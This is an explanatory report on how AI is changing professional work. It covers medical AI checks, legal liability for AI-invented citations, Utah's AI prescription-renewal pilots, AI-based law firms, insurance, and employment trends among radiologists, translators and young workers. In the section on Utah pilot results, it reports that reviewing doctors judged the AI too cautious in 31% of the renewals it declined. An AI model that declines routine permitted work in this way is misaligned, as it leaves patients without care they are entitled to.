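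Smaller studies of AI as an extra check have had mixed results. In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, a hospital switched the AI on and off on alternate days. Emergency doctors' readings of children's X-rays needed correction the next day in 5.7% of cases with AI and 8.6% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The hospital already had a next-day check, which limits how much another check can add.

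A warning also has to lead to action. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which AI analysis of heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weak heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. In another trial, software that flagged possible dementia from patients' records increased diagnoses only when clinics also had patients fill in a questionnaire.

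### Skills that fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem with having people supervise machines. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators keep their skills by using them, and people are bad at watching for rare events. As the machine improves, operators get less practice and the cases left to them get harder.

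Some evidence from medicine suggests that professionals may become less skilled at working without AI after they start using it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

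None of the short trials of doctors with AI could detect such a decline. At Penda, clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red warnings over time, which suggests that feedback from AI can build skill as well as erode it. This may be because they still did the work themselves before the AI commented on it. A hospital that keeps radiologists mainly to check AI may therefore have to let them read some scans without it, which would use up part of the time the AI saved.

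## Court cases, licensing rules and insurance: who answers for a mistake

An employer might keep a professional whose checking adds nothing to an AI's accuracy, because a person or a company must be legally responsible when something goes wrong. A model that reads scans better than a radiologist still can't pay damages or lose a license. Many people therefore expect liability to keep professionals in their jobs. How much it does so depends on whether the professional has to be the one held responsible, which courts, regulators and insurers have started to address.

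### What liability is for

If a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient, liability makes someone pay for another operation. It also gives the surgeon and the hospital a reason to count the swabs. Liability also helps people who can't judge the work themselves. A bank that lends to a company based on its audited accounts relies on the auditor's signature, partly because the auditor would suffer if the accounts were wrong.

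Malpractice law covers careless work by professionals. A patient who sues a doctor over a bad outcome has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the harm.

Product liability falls on whoever makes or sells a defective product, such as a hip implant that breaks. The patient generally has to prove that the implant was defective, but does not have to prove that a particular person was careless. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A new European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it is sold from December 9, 2026. But the directive covers injury and damaged property, so a client who only loses money through an AI's bad legal advice would need another basis for a claim.

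Licensing applies before anyone is harmed. The state forbids people to practice medicine or law without a license, and a professional body can take the license away.

A model can't be liable for malpractice because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. It can't hold a license because the law reserves licenses for people and, in some cases, firms, and losing one wouldn't penalize the model anyway. Neither obstacle depends on how well the model works. Legislators made companies legal persons because it was useful, even though companies don't have bodies or consciences either. For now, anyone with a claim over an AI's mistake has to bring it against someone who built, sold or used the system.

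### Invented cases in court

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. One of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it made up several court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practice in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

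The judge fined the lawyers for abandoning their duty to check the brief, and above all for standing by the cases after the airline's lawyers said they couldn't find them. The judge had no objection to lawyers using AI. The money went to the court, so the fine punished the lawyers without compensating anyone. Nobody qualified had checked the brief, although LoDuca's signature was supposed to assure the court that someone had.

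Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database had 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 2,334 by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

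The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by November 23, a pace of about 200 for the quarter, though courts and the database may still add cases. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem.

The database can't show how often AI fails at legal work, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Most of the cases, according to Hicks, involve people representing themselves. They had no license to lose and often couldn't get a lawyer. The cases involving lawyers show that personal liability doesn't guarantee careful checking.

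Courts have responded by making the duty more explicit and the penalties heavier. A new state rule requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a California attorney from the case and ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). In England, a tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated citations in defending a disciplinary case (Rose, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, 2026).

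But software can check whether a case exists, and Hicks's employer, the nonprofit Free Law Project, offers free tools that do this. Hicks also warns about arguments that are properly sourced but subtly hurt the client. Catching those takes more professional judgment, and a judge is much less likely to notice them and impose a penalty.

### Companies that paid

Liability for an AI's mistake doesn't always fall on a professional. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

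In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it compensated the customer without anyone having to find an employee who had made the mistake.

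In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded the Australian government the last installment of a fee of about A$440,000 for a report on a computer system that penalizes welfare recipients. An academic had noticed references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment in the report. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used a language model. The government department said the report's recommendations still stood, so the refund was for unreliable support rather than a wrong conclusion. Fortune reports that a Deloitte report for a government client in Canada also contained fabrications.

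The developers of the models paid nothing in *Mata* or the Australian case, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* ordered only the airline to pay. In all three cases, whoever had presented the output as their own paid. That has to be a lawyer or the litigant for a court filing, but it can be a company for a chatbot or a consulting report, and a company could pay for an AI's mistakes whether or not it employed a professional to check the work.

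### How jurors assign blame

Few lawsuits over medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 1,300 US adults an account of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI, some that an AI had also missed the problem, and some that the AI had flagged it but the radiologist had disagreed.

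In the brain-bleed case, 73% sided with the patient when the radiologist had rejected the AI's correct finding. That fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and was 56% when no AI was used. The difference between 50% and 56% could be due to chance. In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the radiologist had rejected the AI's correct finding, and 64% when the AI had also missed the cancer.

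The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Jurors could reasonably treat the AI's flag as a warning that a careful doctor would have taken seriously, but they see only the flag that turned out to be right. When the researchers also told participants how often the AI raised false alarms, support for the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 73% to 49%. This information had a much smaller effect in the lung-cancer case.

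These results give radiologists a reason to follow the machine against their own judgment. Suppose a radiologist thinks a flag has a 1-in-50 chance of being right. Ordering another scan is almost no trouble for the radiologist, while ignoring the flag could lead to a lawsuit that is harder to defend because the AI's warning is on file. If the radiologist is right about the odds and orders a scan for every such flag, 49 patients get an unnecessary scan for each one who benefits. That may be worthwhile when the flag is for a brain bleed, but fear of a lawsuit would lead the radiologist to order the scans even when they aren't worthwhile.

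An older experiment had a similar result when the AI recommended standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge doctors whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. Doctors could reduce their risk of liability by accepting AI advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection.

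Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) pointed out in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that courts compare a doctor's decision with standard care. A doctor who gives standard care is therefore fairly safe whatever the AI recommended, while one who follows unusual AI advice may be liable if it turns out badly. This gives doctors a legal reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, and to ignore it when it might improve on current practice.

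The percentages are poor predictions of verdicts because mock jurors read a page of text alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses, get instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. But doctors and hospitals respond to what they fear a jury might do, and a hospital could avoid recorded disagreements with the AI by not buying it.

### Blame without control

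In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a person can be blamed for the failure of an automated system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Many accounts emphasized the pilots' errors. Elish argued that automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

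A 2018 case fits the pattern even better. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, so there was some basis for blaming her. But Uber had made it her job to watch a machine that rarely needed help, and people are bad at that kind of work.

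Professionals who approve AI output risk having to answer for judgments they didn't make. *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer's duty* (Legal Futures, 2026) asks what happens when lawyers are responsible for judgments they may no longer have reasoned through themselves. If a hospital gives a doctor 20 seconds to approve each of an AI's decisions, the doctor's signature gives a patient someone to sue but little reason to trust the decision, because the doctor had too little time to find a mistake.

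A legal requirement for human approval can preserve a professional's job even if the professional no longer exercises judgment. This makes employment figures harder to interpret, since a hospital might keep paying doctors mainly to accept blame.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Some regulators have begun to relax the requirement. In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to approve a program in which AI can legally take part in prescription renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, may use its system to renew about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system can't start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it has to pass complex cases to a doctor.

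The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) separates licensing from liability. The state agrees not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice for these prescription renewals, as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. Patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have against the company. The state also agrees not to discipline a doctor who relies on the system solely as the "named prescriber" and never deals with the patient. So a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who played no part in the decision. The clause protects that doctor from being blamed for the system's mistakes, at least before the licensing authority, but it also means patients can no longer take the name as a sign that a doctor has considered their case.

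Doctronic's application relied partly on a comparison with clinicians on a task other than prescription renewal. In 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's two co-founders co-wrote the study. The result is relevant, since a system that often misunderstood patients would be unsafe for renewals too. But the consultations were about new complaints, and a renewal depends on noticing when a drug someone has taken for years no longer suits them.

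Renewals are also more connected to a doctor's other work than they look. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a visit, where they can check on other health problems, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in a medical journal. A patient who renews online may get every pill on time but miss the blood-pressure check. Utah requires patients to see a doctor at regular intervals, which should limit the number of missed checks.

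Utah's pilot has three phases. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the system proves safe, doctors review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and later they check only a random sample. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterward (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State officials refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every decision.

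Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because a second opinion could only turn a disagreement into an agreement. Doctors considered the AI too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

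Doctronic's own doctors did these reviews, though the state has started an independent one. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. It had therefore produced some evidence that the AI usually agrees with doctors, but none about what happens when no doctor reviews its decisions first.

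Utah went further in autumn 2026, when it allowed another company, Nolla Health, to use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills. The state also brought in outside evaluators that October, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026).

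A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor who co-wrote the 2019 paper on physicians' liability, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may also need approval as a medical device under federal law. The federal regulator has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in prescription renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Companies are therefore free to operate for now, but that could change with a new administration or a serious accident.

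### Law firms built on AI

England allows AI in legal practice but keeps lawyers responsible for it. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which licenses law firms, authorized Garfield.Law, whose AI helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The SRA called it the first purely AI-based firm it had authorized, but named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, the firm must carry insurance, and clients approve each step. The system is not allowed to propose case law, which prevents the mistake the lawyers made in *Mata*.

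In February 2026 the SRA authorized LawFairy, an immigration firm whose software applies rules that people have encoded and flags questions that need human judgment, such as whether an applicant is credible. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports that LawFairy completed its first consumer case that November, a UK visa for a Swiss national. The same month, another newly approved firm, Conclusive Legal, began offering fixed-price litigation and described itself as AI-powered but "human first" (*AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, Legal Futures, 2026).

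*Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) quotes lawyers who disagree about what these approvals mean. Sönke Lund, who chairs an AI working group at the International Bar Association, worries that complaints procedures may not suit disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgment. Philip Young, Garfield's co-founder, says lawyers there rarely need to adjust the AI's documents, so the human reviewer may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". Young has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it would be true of any reviewer who spoils more right answers than they correct wrong ones.

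If Young is right, Garfield could stop reviewing each document and still have a solicitor answer for the firm. One solicitor might then take responsibility for work that once took dozens of solicitors. The SRA's rules require somebody to be accountable, which does much more to prevent the full replacement of lawyers than to prevent a large fall in their number.

### What insurers will cover

Professionals rarely pay large claims themselves because they buy insurance, and the insurer's terms can determine whether a hospital or law firm uses AI. Some insurers have started to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that include professional liability, which would rule out claims arising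 from almost any use of AI.

An exclusion that broad favors lawyers who don't use AI, even if their work contains more mistakes. A lawyer who carefully checks an AI's draft but misses one error could lose cover, because the claim would involve AI.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla began offering one such policy through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. It pays companies when their AI tools perform worse than the insurer expected from its initial assessment. A chatbot that falls from 95% correct answers to 85% might qualify, but a single wrong answer wouldn't. Test scores are useful here because they set the expected level. But the policy leaves out much of what a malpractice policy covers, because a system can harm a client while still scoring as well as expected.

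Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz, quoted in IT Brief UK, said of patients' problems that "we will take the risk". Yet the company's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. A court might not enforce such a disclaimer against an injured patient. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts hadn't worked out who is responsible, mostly because nobody had yet asked them to.

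An AI's mistakes can all happen at once, which makes them harder to insure. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million claim. If their mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will nearly always see fewer than 20. Now suppose one model serves all 1,000 practices and has a 1% chance per year of a fault that causes a claim at every one. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but with the model the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. An insurer that charges the same premiums for both risks can easily go bankrupt covering the model.

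### Could someone else carry the risk?

A legislature could change the liability rules by letting software hold a limited license, requiring its developer to pay for harm, or setting up a compensation fund. One developer has already accepted liability for a narrow task. The maker of IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image, took on liability for the system's diagnoses and bought malpractice insurance. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the system in 2018.

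Making developers liable could encourage care better than making doctors liable. A lawsuit against one doctor may make that doctor more careful, while a developer that pays for a fault can correct it for every patient at once. The developer also controls the design, unlike the doctor in Elish's crumple zone. But an injured patient may find it hard to prove what went wrong inside the software, and a start-up may have few assets beyond its insurance policy.

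Requiring a professional's signature doesn't show that the professional decides better than an AI. If a hospital's insurance policy covers its doctors' mistakes but excludes the AI's, the hospital may keep a doctor who makes more mistakes than the AI would. A clinic may also replace a better doctor with cheap software if injured patients rarely sue, because the clinic then pays for only a small part of the harm.

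Liability still has some value as evidence when an insurer takes it on. An insurer that covers an AI working alone loses money if it underestimates the harm, so it has a stronger reason to be accurate than a vendor announcing a test score. But a policy may have a low limit or a price based on guesswork, so its existence proves little. The premium, exclusions and maximum payout would show much more about what the insurer expects.

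To set a fair premium, an insurer needs to know how often mistakes lead to claims and how much those claims cost. Malpractice insurers can estimate both for doctors from decades of records. In *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, Saag, a practicing doctor, asks how anyone can do the same for an algorithm. A single-task test counts wrong answers, but it doesn't show which ones a colleague would have caught, which would have injured someone, or who would have sued. Even if an algorithm makes no serious errors in 500 cases, its true rate of serious errors could be one in 170 or one in a million, and those rates call for very different premiums.

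Insurers lack claims records for AI that works without a doctor's prior approval. Only letting AI work that way can produce those records, but until they exist, regulators are reluctant to allow it and insurers are reluctant to cover it. Utah's pilots offer a way to build the records gradually, by starting with low-risk drugs and relaxing the review in stages. However, while a doctor approves every prescription first, the claims record reflects the combined work of the doctor and the AI, so an insurer can't use that record by itself to price coverage for the AI without the doctor.

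## What happened to jobs after machines did well at their main task

Insurers have few records of AI working alone, but employment records show what happened to professionals after machines became good at a central part of their work. Some occupations kept growing and others lost work. An early medical program never affected anyone's job.

### A program that matched specialists and went unused

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that used hand-written rules to choose antibiotics. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on meningitis, an infection around the brain that doctors often must treat before they know which organism caused it.

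A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, two less experienced doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment based on the same written summaries. The people had no time limit and could look things up. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription without knowing who had written it or that a computer had taken part.

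The raters accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, between 42.5% and 62.5% of each Stanford specialist's, and 30% of the student's. MYCIN received only two more acceptable ratings than the best specialist (52 to 50), so the study shows that it matched the specialists, not that it was better. As in many later tests, someone else had already examined the patients and written up the findings.

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Its developers had expected doctors to reject it "for mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance", according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the computer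 was busy, this could take 30 minutes to an hour.

The project also lost two of its medical experts and had trouble raising money, and its developers wanted to work on newer systems. Within five years, new antibiotics had made MYCIN's rules outdated.

The biggest practical obstacle for MYCIN was the effort of handing over the case. In economic models of bundling, this kind of effort keeps tasks together in one job. The developers didn't give legal liability as a reason for stopping, though later explanations often mention it and Yu and colleagues listed the law among the unanswered questions. The developers also didn't argue that doctors had some judgment that MYCIN lacked.

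The same group designed its next system, ONCOCIN, around this problem. It advised on chemotherapy, and doctors used it in place of a paper form they already had to fill in, which took five to seven minutes. A Stanford clinic began using it on a limited basis in 1981. Today's models can read a patient's record without anyone retyping it, so MYCIN's failure is weak evidence about whether hospitals will use them.

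### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton clarified in 2025 that his forecast was only about analyzing images.

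The forecast was fairly good about image analysis but bad as career advice. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* counts more than 700 radiology models cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration by 2025, and describes several products that beat radiologists on benchmark tests. The table combines figures from Quiroz-Gutierrez, an official projection from CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, and training figures from *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), an article by the software vendor Synthesis Health.

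| US radiology | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| Job postings | 7,469 in May 2026, including 1,470 open for more than 60 days |
| Training places in diagnostic radiology | 1,241 in 2026, up 31 in a year, with 97.6% filled |
| Projected employment growth, 2024 to 2034 | 5%, compared with 3% for all occupations |

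Radiology training often takes five or six years. With about 1,200 training places a year, five years without new trainees would have left the country with about 6,000 fewer radiologists during a shortage.

### Why hospitals still need them

The most common explanation is that reading images is only part of the job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals where staff radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. But if AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, those hospitals would need 64% as many radiologists. The other tasks can therefore explain why the job survives but not why the number of radiologists has grown. A reader of Mousa's article also pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans.

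AI tools have also been narrower than their test results suggest. Most look for one finding in one type of image, and about 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. A model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from another hospital. Even a tool that works can add to radiologists' workload. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that radiologists have to check every detection to find the false ones.

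Early mammogram software helped radiologists much less in clinics than in tests. In the 1990s, programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms improved radiologists' accuracy in trials. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, started paying extra for their use in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists used them for about 74% of the country's mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. This precedent is becoming less relevant, because newer AI did far better in the MASAI screening trial and more general models may check for many findings at once.

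Growing demand best explains the growth in numbers. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive at plain X-rays and 98% more productive at CT scans within a year. Across the US, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008, and according to Mousa no radiologists lost their jobs. If a tool cuts the time per scan by 20% and the number of scans rises by 25%, the total hours of work stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

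Case loads in radiology rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, but cheaper reading was only one possible cause. The population aged and more people had health insurance, which would have raised demand even without AI. Hospitals that can't fill their vacancies have little reason to dismiss anyone. A vendor's report described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) concludes that the shortage leads hospitals to buy AI for extra capacity rather than to replace radiologists.

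Finally, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, and Medicare pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Some employers want this to change. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an article by a vendor that disagrees, quotes Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals: "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." However, like the rule that a solicitor must answer for an AI-based law firm, the payment rule would still allow far fewer radiologists, so it can't explain the rise either.

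All four explanations fit the same employment figures but lead to different predictions. If radiologists have kept their jobs because the tools are narrow, better models could end that protection soon. If the payment rule has protected them, that protection could last until Congress or the agencies change the rule, however good the models become. Growing demand protects them only as long as the number of scans rises faster than the time per scan falls.

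### Translators and freelance writers

Translators have fared worse. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Frey, who co-wrote the 47% estimate, and Llanos-Paredes compared 695 US local labor markets and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that the US would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. That is a large effect for a small occupation, but employment did not collapse.

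Pay can also fall without affecting job counts, especially where many people are self-employed. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages probably overstate the losses across the profession.

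Freelance writers lost work soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that Upwork freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than others. A good record did not protect them. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that within eight months, clients' postings for work that AI could easily do had fallen by 21% relative to postings for manual work, and writing fell most.

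The two results differ partly because they measure different things. Someone who posts fewer small jobs may still hire the same trusted freelancer for the rest. Both also measure the effect of models much weaker than today's.

These losses fit the idea of a weak bundle. A client who orders an article from a freelancer has already separated the writing from the rest of the work, written a brief and agreed to judge the finished text. Switching to AI then takes little extra work, and in most cases no law requires a person to sign the article. An in-house editor who writes the same kind of article may also decide what to publish, talk to sources and answer for mistakes.

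AI also increased the competition that writers face, so they can lose sales even if no client replaces them with AI. A 2026 study by Reimers and Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined (cited in Demirer, Musolff and Yang, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026).

### Young workers in exposed jobs

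*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence across occupations. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The study found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

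Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

About half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, so the 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but didn't dismiss them at a higher rate. Some people of the same age may have started in less exposed jobs.

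The pattern across jobs does suggest that AI had a role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used usage data from Anthropic's Claude models to separate occupations in which AI mostly does the task from those in which it mostly helps a person do it. Youth employment fell in the first group but not in the second. Employment of experienced workers also grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge.

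But the estimate is sensitive to education. Without adjustments, youth employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced this to nine points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to eight, which could be due to chance. A general slump in graduate hiring might explain the difference. Alternatively, AI may be especially good at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and employment in more and less exposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their results as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the decline.

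Remote work is a rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler analyzed 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries, according to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Jobs that people can do from home are often also jobs that AI can help with, and once the researchers separated the two, the effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappeared. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. The two studies use different data, and the disagreement is unresolved.

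Records of individual firms are more direct evidence than an occupation's exposure to AI, which doesn't show whether an employer uses it. AI World describes a 2025 study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum that covered 285,000 firms. From early 2023, junior hiring slowed sharply at firms that advertised for people to integrate AI, while senior employment kept growing. These firms chose to adopt AI, though, and may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors.

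Results from France are similar to the American ones. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment hadn't noticeably fallen.

The Canadian evidence is weaker. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette had earlier found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure. Statistics Canada also reports that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in 2024–25 and that about 6% of those, or less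 than 1% of all businesses, had cut jobs because of it.

A weak economy could explain much of Canada's problem. *The Weakest Link*, from the Centre for the Study of Living Standards, reports that unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds was above 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers do the office work that AI is best at. However, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, while workers in both groups lost or left jobs at about the same rates. As in the US, any effect of AI would be on people trying to enter the exposed occupations.

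### From more code to more software

Software developers record nearly every step of their work, and those records can show how a gain on one task affects the whole job. Developers save changes in small batches called commits, submit them for colleagues to check in a pull request, and eventually publish a release that people can use.

Demirer, an economist who helped develop the chain model, and two colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

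| What they counted | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
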